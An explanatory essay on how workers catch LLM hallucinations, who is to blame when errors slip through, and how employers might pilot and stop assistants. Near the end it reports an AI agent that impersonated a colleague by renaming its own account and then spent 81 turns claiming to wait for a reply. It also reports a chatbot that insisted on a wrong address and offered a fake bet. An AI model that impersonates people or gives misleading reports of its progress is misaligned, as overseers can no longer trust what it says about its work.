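A technician will check more answers, and so catch more errors, if each check takes seconds instead of minutes. It also helps if the assistant declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer, because the technician can then see the failure without having to suspect anything. Instructions alone can make an assistant decline more often. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 mini how many points it would gain or lose for each kind of response. The share of wrong answers among those it gave fell from 53% to 36%, but it answered only 56% of the questions, and people still have to catch the remaining wrong answers.

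### Showing how sure the model is

A language model gives every token a probability, so an assistant can mark the doubtful ones in colour. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) tested this with 120 paid online workers, who used a search tool built on GPT-3 to compare pairs of cars by the ratio of cargo space to length. For the last pair, the tool's first answer often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up, which was far too small. When all the text was plain, 26% of participants chose the right car. The figure rose to 53% when the tool marked in red any number with a probability of 50% or less, and to 58% when it also marked the other numbers in green.

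The colours helped because they led people to ask again. Among participants whose first question covered the whole comparison, 15 of 31 who saw the colours asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 who didn't see them. Asking again took extra time, but it was unusually reliable because the researchers had given the tool the correct measurements for every query after the first. They had also arranged for the model to have low confidence in the wrong numbers. A workshop assistant might give a wrong torque with high confidence and repeat it when asked again.

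A later experiment found no benefit from showing users a model's unaltered uncertainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 US graduates eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Shading the uncertain words raised the share of answers that participants accepted from 67% to 73%. Showing a score for each step of the reasoning reduced web searches from 34% of questions to 25%, perhaps because participants relied on the scores instead of checking. Participants were right 66% of the time without a display and 62% to 65% with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

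Highlighting the least probable tokens can miss errors because a token's probability reflects uncertainty about the next word rather than about the fact. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) gives an example of code that contains 1 where it should have −1. Marking the least probable tokens highlights the function's name, which is correct, while marking the parts that a programmer would probably edit highlights the error. Similarly, a model could give similar probabilities to "tighten" and "torque", which are both correct, and then give a high probability to an incorrect value, such as 65.

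Confidence stated in words or percentages has similar problems. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, however good or bad their explanations were. Newer models may do better, but a technician can't use confidence scores to find the wrong answers if the scores are high for every answer.

People disagree about what a chatbot's confidence score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right, and others took it to mean that 85% of the answer was right. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again.

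Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 US AI users a screenshot of one answer about house plants, physics or a blood-pressure drug. Some of the drug answers gave a starting dose five times too high. Participants rated the accuracy of answers labelled high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62. The labels made even less difference for the medical question, where a warning matters most. Participants did not have to act on the answer, so people at work might take a warning more seriously.

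### Links to sources

A link makes an answer easier to check if it leads straight to the evidence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 US adults answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional assistant. Half of the assistant's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with three links, an explanation, both or neither.

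| Participants who answered correctly | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| With links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Links on their own helped in both columns, but more than two-thirds of participants still accepted the wrong answer. Most of them (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the assistant was wrong, participants who had opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not. Participants chose whether to open links, so part of that gap may be because more careful people opened them.

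Even 37% is low, considering that the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Participants spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a link and one minute when they didn't. A technician would need less time if the link opened the right page of the manual with the torque highlighted. People interviewed by Warren and colleagues similarly asked for short extracts next to the answer.

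Links can also reassure people who never open them. When an answer was wrong, participants' average confidence in their final answers was 5.43 on a seven-point scale if it came with links and 4.92 if it didn't. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites earlier findings that users tend to trust answers with references, even if the references are irrelevant or invented. They lose that trust when they check the references and discover the problem.

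An assistant may also cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology physicians gave up correct answers more often when they believed a source supported the assistant's wrong one. An employer can reduce this risk by having the software display the cited passage, although a technician, for example, still has to confirm that the passage concerns the right part.

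### Explanations

In the experiment with links, explanations made people agree with the assistant more often, whether it was right or wrong. Based on the figures in the table, if the assistant had been right 95% of the time, explanations would have raised participants' overall accuracy by about 10 points but lowered their catch rate.

Some explanations did expose errors. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the assistant said yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Those figures put Brazil's share at about half, so a reader could see the contradiction without opening a link. Participants answered correctly 30% of the time when the assistant's wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 17% when the explanation was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted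 themselves, so the difference may partly reflect easier questions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than doing the task. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier experiments that the value of an explanation depends on the effort involved. If an assistant tells a technician, "Use 65 newton metres because this joint carries a heavy load," the explanation sounds reasonable but gives the technician nothing to check. "65 newton metres, from the row for 12-millimetre bolts" helps much more, because a technician holding a 10-millimetre bolt can see that the assistant used the wrong row.

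### Deciding before seeing the answer

Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept an answer, for instance by asking for their own decision first. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues found that these methods reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. But Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues report in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) that people found the most effective versions frustrating and cumbersome. The dislike is understandable, because if the assistant is right 99 times out of 100, a worker who decides first does extra work 99 times to catch one error.

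Ghosh and colleagues tested a different kind of forcing with 214 people who reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained errors. Before judging a draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to predict what would happen if one step changed, and the rest did both or neither.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who imagined a changed step accepted the most. Neither group differed clearly from people who had no questions. Participants still found the questions about changed steps more helpful. The evidence for the questions about assumptions is also weak, because that group gave less accurate feedback than people without questions after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks.

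People who decide before seeing the assistant's answer can still abandon a correct decision. Chanda and colleagues had every physician answer before seeing the assistant's advice, and when the advice was wrong, the physicians still changed about a third of their correct answers. A technician who has never seen a particular bolt before has no answer to commit to, but a rough estimate could still help. Someone who has written down "40 to 50" is more likely to question an answer of 65 than someone who has written nothing.

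### Checks by ordinary software

Ordinary software can check an answer before the technician sees it. For a torque value, the program would read the number and unit from the assistant's answer, convert the unit if necessary, and compare the result with the approved limits for the part. If the limits for a bolt are 42 to 48 newton metres and the assistant answers 65, the program would withhold the instruction and display "65 is outside the approved range". The technician would then fetch the manual, just as they would after seeing "part not found".

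How much this protects depends on how narrow the limits are. The limits in this table are invented, and the correct torque is 45.

| Assistant's answer | Limits for all bolts of this size (30–70) | Limits for this part (42–48) | Exact value for this part (45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,500 newton metres | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| 65 newton metres | Passes | Stopped | Stopped |
| 47 newton metres | Passes | Passes | Stopped |
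| 45 foot-pounds (61 newton metres), if the program ignores units | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 45 newton metres, but with a step missing | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The wide limits mainly stop absurd answers, which a mechanic would probably notice anyway. The narrow limits stop 65 but need an entry for each part. If a workshop has a table of exact values, the software can print the value directly. None of these methods helps if the assistant identifies the wrong part.

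The main drawback is that someone must keep the limits up to date. If the manufacturer raises the torque to 52 and nobody updates the limits, the program will block the correct answer. Technicians who see many such false alarms may start to override them. The check also doesn't help with questions that have no numerical answer, such as which panel to open first.

Automatic checks can easily miss problems nobody foresaw. Wu reviewed 15 silent failures in an assistant system and found that the existing checks could have prevented none of them and would have given a partial warning of 2. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that type of problem. Checks added after the failures could at least partly block 13 of the 15 from happening again. A workshop can likewise expect each new check to guard mostly against errors that somebody has already found.

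The checks can also fail without anyone noticing. Wu found 67 checks that had run no code for months but reported success every time. Wu discovered the fault by deliberately breaking something that a new check was supposed to detect and seeing the check report no problem. A workshop could test its torque check the same way by entering 65 once a week to see whether it stops.

### A second model as checker

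Another LLM can check answers that no fixed rule covers, such as a procedure with several steps. A checker helps least when it shares the assistant's errors. If an assistant gives 20 wrong answers in 1,000 and a checker catches 90% of them, 2 get through. But if both models learned the same false association behind 5 of the 20, the checker misses those 5 and 1 or 2 of the others, more than three times as many. The lawyer in the Affable Avenue case ran citations through AI programs and still filed false ones. Giving the checker the relevant manual page should help, because it can then compare the answer with evidence instead of relying on memory.

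Checkers can also reject correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against criteria such as price and service. Half of the recommendations failed one criterion, and the evidence always included a customer review that revealed the problem. Some recommendations came with a trace, an account of the steps the assistant had supposedly taken to verify its choice.

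The models caught more than 99% of the errors with or without a convincing trace, but detailed traces raised the share of correct recommendations they rejected from 39% to 60%. The increase came mainly from three open-weight models, which anyone can run. The worst of these, Qwen3-next-80b, went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96% when the trace also included a claim that a criterion had been double-checked. The rejection rates of two Claude Opus models rose only slightly. Qwen reported about 94% confidence when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95% when it rightly accepted one, so its confidence did not show when it was wrong.

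Much of the problem arose because the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, so the checkers often could not match the evidence to the recommendation. Adding the name cut Qwen's wrong rejections from 96% to 65%. The equivalent in a workshop is to label every extract from a manual with its part number.

False alarms matter more when the assistant is usually right. Chen and colleagues calculate that when half the answers are wrong, a detailed trace is worthwhile if a missed error is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If the assistant were wrong once in 100 answers and checkers made mistakes at the same rates, the trace would add about 208 false alarms per 1,000 answers and prevent only 0.14 missed errors. A missed error would then have to be about 1,500 times as bad as a false alarm to make the trace worthwhile. Even without traces, the checkers would reject nearly 400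 correct answers per 1,000, and a technician would have to look up every one.

### Training, feedback and planted errors

People need feedback to learn from errors they would not discover themselves. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) tested 254 Czech speakers on pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants who were told after each pair whether they were right got better at telling the texts apart. Those without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident, a problem that feedback largely removed. In contrast, *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) found that feedback made no difference when people judged short self-descriptions. Both experiments tested whether people could identify who wrote a text, not whether they could judge if it was true.

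In a test by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed nearly twice as many silent defects after seeing their first results. General instruction seems less useful, since physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI still did worse when its advice was flawed.

An employer could provide regular feedback by planting errors. A supervisor would add a few known wrong answers to the assistant's output, and the software would reveal each one as soon as the technician accepted or rejected it. Technicians would also encounter errors more often. A technician who asks 50 questions a day of an assistant that is wrong 1% of the time meets one error every two days. Planting one error a day would raise that to three every two days.

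Planted errors also let the employer measure the catch rate, though only roughly at first. If technicians catch 12 of 20, the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. The estimate will also be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than the assistant's own. A planted torque value could end up on a real bolt, so it is safer to use practice jobs, or to have the software reveal the error before the technician can start work.

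None of these experiments tested whether the benefit lasted for weeks. The programmers' extra alertness after a visible failure seemed to fade after one correct task, which suggests that planted errors would have to continue indefinitely and that an annual course would probably not be enough.

### Which measures have the best evidence

This ranking goes by how well the evidence shows that a measure stops wrong answers or helps people catch them.

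| Measure | Best evidence | Tests with professionals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limits and approved tables | Certain to stop the errors they cover if they work, but they cover few | One assistant system in daily use by its owner |
| 2. Links to sources | Randomised experiment, 10 points more wrong answers caught | Physicians on test cases, all with sources |
| 3. Deciding first | One positive experiment in 2021, mixed results since for related methods | Physicians on test cases, all deciding first |
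| 4. Showing uncertainty | One success with a favourable set-up, no gain in accuracy in a later experiment | None |
| 5. Feedback on planted errors | Improvement between two rounds, with no comparison group | Programmers on short set tasks |
| 6. A second model as checker | Very high detection when the evidence is visible, many false alarms | None, since models did all the checking |

Ordinary explanations are missing from the ranking because the best experiment found that they lowered the catch rate.

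None of these studies compared professionals with and without a safeguard during their ordinary work. The closest real example is Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed invented material despite its compulsory training and citation review. The case shows that both safeguards can fail together, but not how many false citations they had caught before. An employer could introduce a safeguard in one workshop before another and compare how many wrong answers workers catch in each.

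## Who is responsible for an error that gets through?

Suppose the bolt that a technician tightened to 65 newton metres breaks, and investigators trace the figure to an LLM assistant. The technician set the wrench. The employer chose the assistant and decided how much time technicians had for checking. A developer built a model that gives wrong figures in the same tone as right ones. The technician is the easiest person to blame, as the last one who could have stopped the error. The argument that it would be unfair to blame the technician alone has three premises:

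1. People deserve blame for an error only if they could have known about it and could have acted on that knowledge.
2. A silent error gives no sign of being wrong.
3. Employers often leave workers no time to check.

### What the technician could have known

Nothing in the answer showed that the torque was wrong, but the technician could have known that the assistant is sometimes wrong and that the manual was on the shelf. People usually blame others for not knowing something that a reasonable check would have revealed. A driver who never has the brakes tested is at fault when they fail, even if the brakes felt fine that morning. So an error with no visible sign excuses the technician only if it would have been unreasonable to expect them to check the answer.

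Many professionals would reply that it is always reasonable to expect people to check. A lawyer or engineer who signs a document vouches for its contents, whether they came from a trainee, a database or an LLM, and other people rely on the signature because the signer can't blame the source. On this view, anyone who has read that an assistant can make mistakes has been warned, even if nothing marks a particular error.

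The warning applies equally to every answer. A technician who asks 50 questions a day and needs five minutes to look up each answer would spend more than four hours a day checking. If the employer allows one hour, the technician can check 12 answers and must use the other 38 unchecked. If one answer in 100 is wrong, about two wrong answers a week will go unchecked. The technician still chooses which 12 to check, and deserves blame for checking a cabin screw instead of a flight-control bolt. But whoever set the one-hour limit decided that most answers would go unchecked.

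Employers do sometimes leave too little time to check AI output. Mary Tate and Haibo Yang, who study information management in New Zealand, held an industry panel on using generative AI. In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, they write that one employee can now generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes that takes an expert hours to correct. Reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes "let it go". In other cases, lack of time is a poor excuse. The police could have looked up the invented football match in a minute, and Sullivan & Cromwell had a separate procedure for reviewing citations.

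The duty to vouch for one's work is therefore fair only to people who have the knowledge and time to check it and who can refuse to sign. Most lawyers can do this, but an apprentice with a queue of aircraft waiting may not be able to. The employer also knew the tool was unreliable, found out earlier, and had more power to act on it. Blaming one person does not clear another. A technician who skips an easy check on a critical bolt can be fully to blame, and so can the manager who told the whole shift to hurry.

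### Responsibility without authority

This problem is older than LLMs. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods analysed an imaginary computer consultant. The user types in the data, the program recommends a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. The user is responsible for the outcome and has the authority to override the program, but perhaps only in principle. If the consequences of wrongly overriding the program are too serious, the user may always go along with it. Other users may reject everything, perhaps by finding reasons to call the program unreliable. Woods called this a double bind of responsibility and authority. People who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over responsibility and authority together.

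In the article republished by the Kansas Press Association, Feigh applies the double bind to generative AI, where the system exercises practical authority while the human remains responsible. A workshop manager could easily create this bind by asking technicians to explain every job that took longer than the assistant's estimate. A technician who doubted a torque value and checked the manual would have to justify the delay, usually after finding that the assistant was right, while one who followed the assistant would have nothing to explain unless a bolt broke.

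Woods thought designers should treat a program's output as evidence for the user's decision, rather than as a solution to accept or reject. An assistant built that way would show the technician the relevant row of the torque table and let them read the figure themselves. The assistant could still show the wrong row, but the person responsible would have evidence to judge.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame despite having had limited control over the failure. This protects the technology's reputation, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

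One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining backup pumps, which made the accident worse. Early headlines blamed human error, but the design of the control room had misled the operators, and managers had put up with a troublesome filter for weeks rather than shut down the reactor.

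Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software fault. Its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose, so technicians gave it again. Lawsuits and newspapers blamed the manufacturer rather than the technicians, who could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. Investigators had also already found the cause by the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose.

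An assistant can give a wrong torque value without any sign of the error, as the Therac-25 display did. But the technician had a manual within reach, so an investigator can always say that checking it would have caught the mistake. The technician could therefore become a moral crumple zone, blamed for the assistant's error even though it was silent, especially if the workshop kept no log of the assistant's answers.

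People have long blamed an error on whoever was closest to it. Woods and Cook's *Perspectives on Human Error* begins with the astronomer Maskelyne, who fired an assistant in 1796 because the assistant's observations did not match his own. The astronomer Bessel later studied the case and found systematic factors behind the imprecise observations, which the firing had not addressed. Similarly, firing a technician who missed an AI assistant's error would leave the same AI in use.

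The crumple zone describes how blame shifts, but it doesn't show that the operator was innocent. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its software had misclassified her and Uber had disabled the car's automatic braking. The safety driver may also have been watching a television show. Uber and the driver can both be at fault. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, which courts have divided differently.

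### What courts have decided

Courts have been strict with lawyers. Under US federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, as far as the lawyer can tell after a reasonable inquiry. A lawyer who cites an invented case has usually made no such inquiry, so it is no defence that an AI assistant supplied the citation. In *Mata v. Avianca* and the Affable Avenue case, the lawyers also filed more false material after the judge had questioned their citations, so they could no longer argue that they had no sign of the errors.

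Customers have fared better than lawyers. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave the impression that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and Air Canada refused the refund.

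Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it used, so the error may not have been an LLM's hallucination.

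A German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, reached a similar result in May 2026. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a chatbot on a cosmetic medicine company's website had wrongly described the company's two doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine. The court held the doctors, who run the company, responsible regardless of the data behind the chatbot. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the ruling was not final in June because the court had allowed an appeal.

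DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for their own chatbots, meaning liable even if they took care. That goes further than the tribunal did in Moffatt's case, where it required negligence. But the tribunal inferred negligence without naming any precaution Air Canada should have taken, so the practical difference may be small.

Later in May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on the AI-generated overviews in Google's search results. When someone searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", a search that Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, a connection that none of the linked pages made. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement and issued an interim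 order against repeating most of the claims. Such an order doesn't require proof of fault.

Google argued that users know they should not trust AI output blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that a false statement does not become harmless because further research could disprove it. The overview was self-contained and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to read every linked page. The same objection applies to an employer who buys an assistant to save time and then blames a technician for not looking up every answer.

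A Chinese developer won a lawsuit over a hallucination by its LLM app, which gave the wrong campus address to a user asking about university admissions. The app insisted the address was right, promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong, and invited the user to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court, which the user did. According to Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, the court held that the promise did not bind the developer and that generative AI is a service rather than a product, so strict product liability does not apply. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) reports that the developer met its duty of care by using common methods to improve accuracy and by reminding users that answers might be wrong.

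The Hangzhou and Munich cases involved different kinds of complainants as well as different laws. The Hangzhou complainant had used the app and could have read its reminders. The Munich publisher had not asked for the overview, and a warning to Google's users would not have repaired the publisher's reputation. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* describes courts in China, Germany and the United States as increasingly holding AI providers responsible for managing the risk of hallucination. The Hangzhou decision fits that description only if reasonable precautions and clear warnings count as managing the risk.

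California's AB 316, passed in 2025, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. As DLA Piper points out, defendants can still present evidence that other people were partly at fault. An employer could therefore argue that the technician was partly at fault.

None of these rulings concerns a worker who acted on a false answer from an employer's assistant. A technician who did so would be like Moffatt, because the company provided the system that gave the answer, but also like a lawyer, because the technician signed for work that others rely on. In common-law countries, employers generally have to compensate people whom their employees negligently injure at work, so the technician would seldom pay for the damage personally but could still lose a job or a licence.

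### Candour and confident tone

The reminders that helped the Chinese developer in court are of little use to a workshop, because "AI can make mistakes" is true both of an assistant that is wrong once in 20 answers and of one that is wrong once in 2,000. At the earlier break-even point of about 2.1%, a technician who wants to save time should look up every torque value from the less accurate assistant and none from the other. A developer that knows roughly how often its assistant is wrong, but publishes only the reminder, withholds the fact the buyer most needs.

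Developers can fairly reply that they don't know the error rate in any particular workshop. But they do know their own test results, how many questions the tests contained and where the model did worst. They could publish all of that, though they have commercial reasons not to. Woods already saw developers worry in 1985 that explaining how their programs reached a solution would help competitors.

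A harder question is whether the confident tone itself misleads. In 2024, Hicks, Humphries and Slater called the output of language models "bullshit". They distinguish soft bullshit, which is indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They consider the output at least soft bullshit, and think the case for calling it hard depends on whether a program designed to seem like a truthful speaker can count as having intentions.

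One reply is that models have usable internal signals of uncertainty. If so, the label may not apply to them, but the developer's position is worse. If there is a signal that an answer is doubtful and the finished product still states the answer flatly, somebody has built or accepted a product that discards the warning.

Nobody accuses a lookup program of deceit for printing "45" without hedging, but somebody entered that figure and can be asked about it. Similarly, a colleague who speaks confidently and turns out to be wrong loses credibility. The Chinese app's promise of ¥100,000 imitated a bet, which is persuasive because the person making it has money to lose. The app had no money to lose, and the court held that its developer did not owe the ¥100,000 either.

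An assistant's confident tone can mislead users even if no one intends it to. Hedging every answer would not help, because a technician would soon ignore doubts that appeared next to correct and incorrect figures alike. Developers owe users wording that becomes less certain when the model does, as far as current methods allow.

### People who never chose the tool

An employer who compares only the time an assistant saves with the time lost to rework leaves out the other people its errors can affect. Passengers on the aircraft did not choose the assistant and save no time by it. They cannot check the torque, and nobody asks whether they accept the risk. A patient whose doctor signs a faulty note is in a similar position, as is the child in the Crown Prosecution Service case. Affable Avenue lost its lawsuit because of its lawyer's conduct.

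Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, argue that healthcare providers must make a good-faith attempt to tell patients the truth, whereas a chatbot will sometimes present falsehoods that patients cannot recognise. Even an answer that suits most readers can harm some patients. Advising someone who says a drug cartel is after them to go into hiding may be sensible if the danger is real, but it can reinforce the delusion of a patient with paranoid schizophrenia. The patient may well find the advice appropriate, so a rule that users must check the output would not protect them.

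A client who is told that an assistant helped with a report can ask for extra checks. Disclosure does much less for a passenger, who can hardly ask about each bolt. For people in that position, it matters more that somebody has to compensate them. In a related point, LG München I said that the publisher might have had no remedy if Google had to act only on obvious violations, because the linked websites had never made the false statement.

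Assigning responsibility by blame could leave a similar gap. Perhaps the technician had no time to check, the employer bought a well-tested assistant, and the developer took every usual precaution. Nobody deserves much blame, but the passenger is still injured. It seems fairer for the employer to pay than for the passenger to bear the loss, because the employer chose the tool and profits from the time it saves. Fault matters more in deciding whom to discipline.

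### Novices

Novices are the most likely to be blamed because they catch the fewest errors. At the rates in the mammography experiment, a hospital that disciplined radiologists for each error they made after a wrong suggestion would punish the least experienced almost 1.5 times as often as the most experienced, even if both groups had been equally careful.

Workplaces have always supervised novices because they make more mistakes. An assistant makes supervision harder, because a novice's work looks like an expert's whenever the assistant is right. A novice is also less to blame than a veteran for accepting the same wrong torque value, if blame depends on what a person could have known. That is a reason not to let novices sign off alone on work they did with an assistant.

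Experts could review the work instead, but they may already have too much to review. According to Tate and Yang, the person who drafted a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and generative AI has reversed those shares. They found burnout and high turnover among expert reviewers in the organisations they spoke with. If the experts resign, their replacements may be junior colleagues who trust the output more and sign it off faster. Some firms are also hiring fewer juniors, which leaves fewer people who could become expert reviewers later.

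## When should an organisation deploy an assistant that hallucinates?

Staff will miss some of an assistant's errors however their work is arranged, so an employer has to judge each use by how much harm a missed error would do and how hard the answers are to check. In *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, the consultant John D. Cook graphs the cost of an error on the horizontal axis and the cost of checking on the vertical axis.

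An organisation should avoid using an assistant for tasks where errors do serious harm and are hard to check. For such tasks, Cook suggests either limiting the damage an error does or making checking easier. Generating pictures is safer, because a bad picture usually does little harm and the user can see that it is bad. Text read aloud by a computer is also fairly easy to check, but the harm from an error depends on what listeners expect. With code, both the harm and the difficulty of checking vary widely. Experienced programmers can find the faults in code they could have written themselves, but a non-programmer should not generate code for a safety-critical system.

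A task's position on the graph depends on the workplace as well as the assistant. An answer about torque moves down if the manual is open on the bench, and left if a second mechanic measures every bolt before anyone closes the panel. An employer also needs to know how often the assistant is wrong, how many of its errors people catch, and how well they would do without it, none of which the graph shows.

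### A procedure in six steps

1. Name what workers would use instead of the assistant, and estimate how often that leads to errors.
2. Work out what a missed error would cost, who would bear the cost, and whether anyone could undo the damage.
3. Find out whether the worker can check an answer against an independent source, and time the check.
4. Run a pilot with planted errors to measure the catch rate.
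5. Choose a form of use: free answers, quotations from approved documents only, drafts that must pass tests, or no use at all.
6. Decide who will monitor the assistant and what result will stop its use.

The first consideration is the alternative to the assistant, because neither assistants nor technicians are perfect. A footnote in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards institute, notes that calling something harmful presumes a baseline that it makes worse. For torque values, the baseline might be a technician who sometimes reads the wrong row of a printed manual. A search engine may be a worse baseline than it looks, because some now put an AI-written overview above the results, like the one in the Munich case.

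The harm from a missed error includes harm to passengers as well as to the workshop. It also matters whether the damage can be undone. A second email can correct a wrong room number, and a mechanic can reopen a panel, but nobody can reverse a death. When the worst outcome is permanent, the employer should estimate its likelihood separately, because the average harm is not enough to base a decision on.

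A source is independent only if the assistant did not produce it. Sometimes an independent source also disappears, as with AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the notes. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test consultation in which a clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint, then decided on a wrist brace. The scribe's note recorded the splint as applied. The example comes from *One note in three* by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 618 findings of error, not all of them distinct.

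A clinician who reads that note the same afternoon will probably remember the brace, but might not a week later. *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, advice from NHS England, the body that runs England's public health service, tells clinicians to check every note while a meaningful review is still possible. It also suggests telling patients that the clinician will delete the recording after checking the notes. Deletion protects privacy, but nobody can then compare the note with what people said, so a hospital that wants to audit its scribe has to do so before the recording is deleted.

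### Running the pilot and setting the stopping rule

The pilot should use the workshop's own questions, sorted by type, because leading AI systems can do well on a difficult task and fail at a simpler one. Bengio and colleagues call these abilities "jagged".

Planted errors should be rare enough not to make technicians more watchful. If five technicians each ask 50 questions a day and the supervisor plants one error per 100 answers, the workshop collects 100 planted errors in 40 working days, or about two months. That would fit within the four months that NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* allows for a pilot of an AI scribe. The guidance also tells hospitals to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Even a careful pilot may overstate the catch rate, because technicians who know about the test will probably check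 more than they will a year later.

An organisation can use an assistant differently for different types of question. It can let the assistant answer freely where errors do little harm. If the software only lets the assistant quote approved documents, the assistant can still pick the wrong row of a table, but it cannot invent one. The organisation can require tests for code, although tests that never try a refund will not reveal that the code ignores refunds. Not using the assistant is the right choice when errors would do serious harm, nobody can check the answers in time and the alternative works tolerably well.

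The employer should write the stopping rule before the launch, while no one depends on the tool. Otherwise people may see the warning signs and carry on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of AI agents, LLM systems that carry out a task over many steps. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those (about 60 runs) no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

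In another reported case, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some files. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, and nothing in the system made it stop and check.

Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so their figures do not show how often such warnings work. They also used another LLM to read and classify the runs. People might do better than these agents, but the Post Office did not, despite years of complaints about Horizon.

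A workable rule specifies how many errors are too many and who switches the assistant off. Suppose a senior mechanic checks 300 of the assistant's answers against the manual each month, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each, and switches the assistant off if two or more are wrong. An assistant that errs once in 1,000 answers would fail this audit about 4% of the time, and one that errs once in 100 would fail it about 80% of the time. The workshop could also switch the assistant off immediately if it gives a single wrong torque for a flight-control bolt.

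### The torque question

The next two cases use invented figures. In both, the assistant gets one answer in 100 wrong, and users catch 40% of the errors when it answers freely.

A technician takes five minutes to look up a torque value in the printed manual and gets it wrong twice in 1,000 lookups. The average harm from a missed error is equivalent to 5,000 minutes, including the small chance that a bolt fails in flight. Asking the assistant for a free-form answer takes half a minute.

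The workshop could instead restrict the assistant to showing the relevant row of the approved torque table with its part number. Reading the row and comparing the part number takes one minute. The assistant still picks the wrong row once in 100 questions, but technicians notice 90% of these errors because the part numbers don't match, and they then go to the manual.

| Per 1,000 torque questions (invented) | Printed manual | Free answers | Quoted table row |
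|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent asking, reading and looking up | 5,000 | 520 | 1,045 |
| Wrong torques used | 2 | 6 | 1 |
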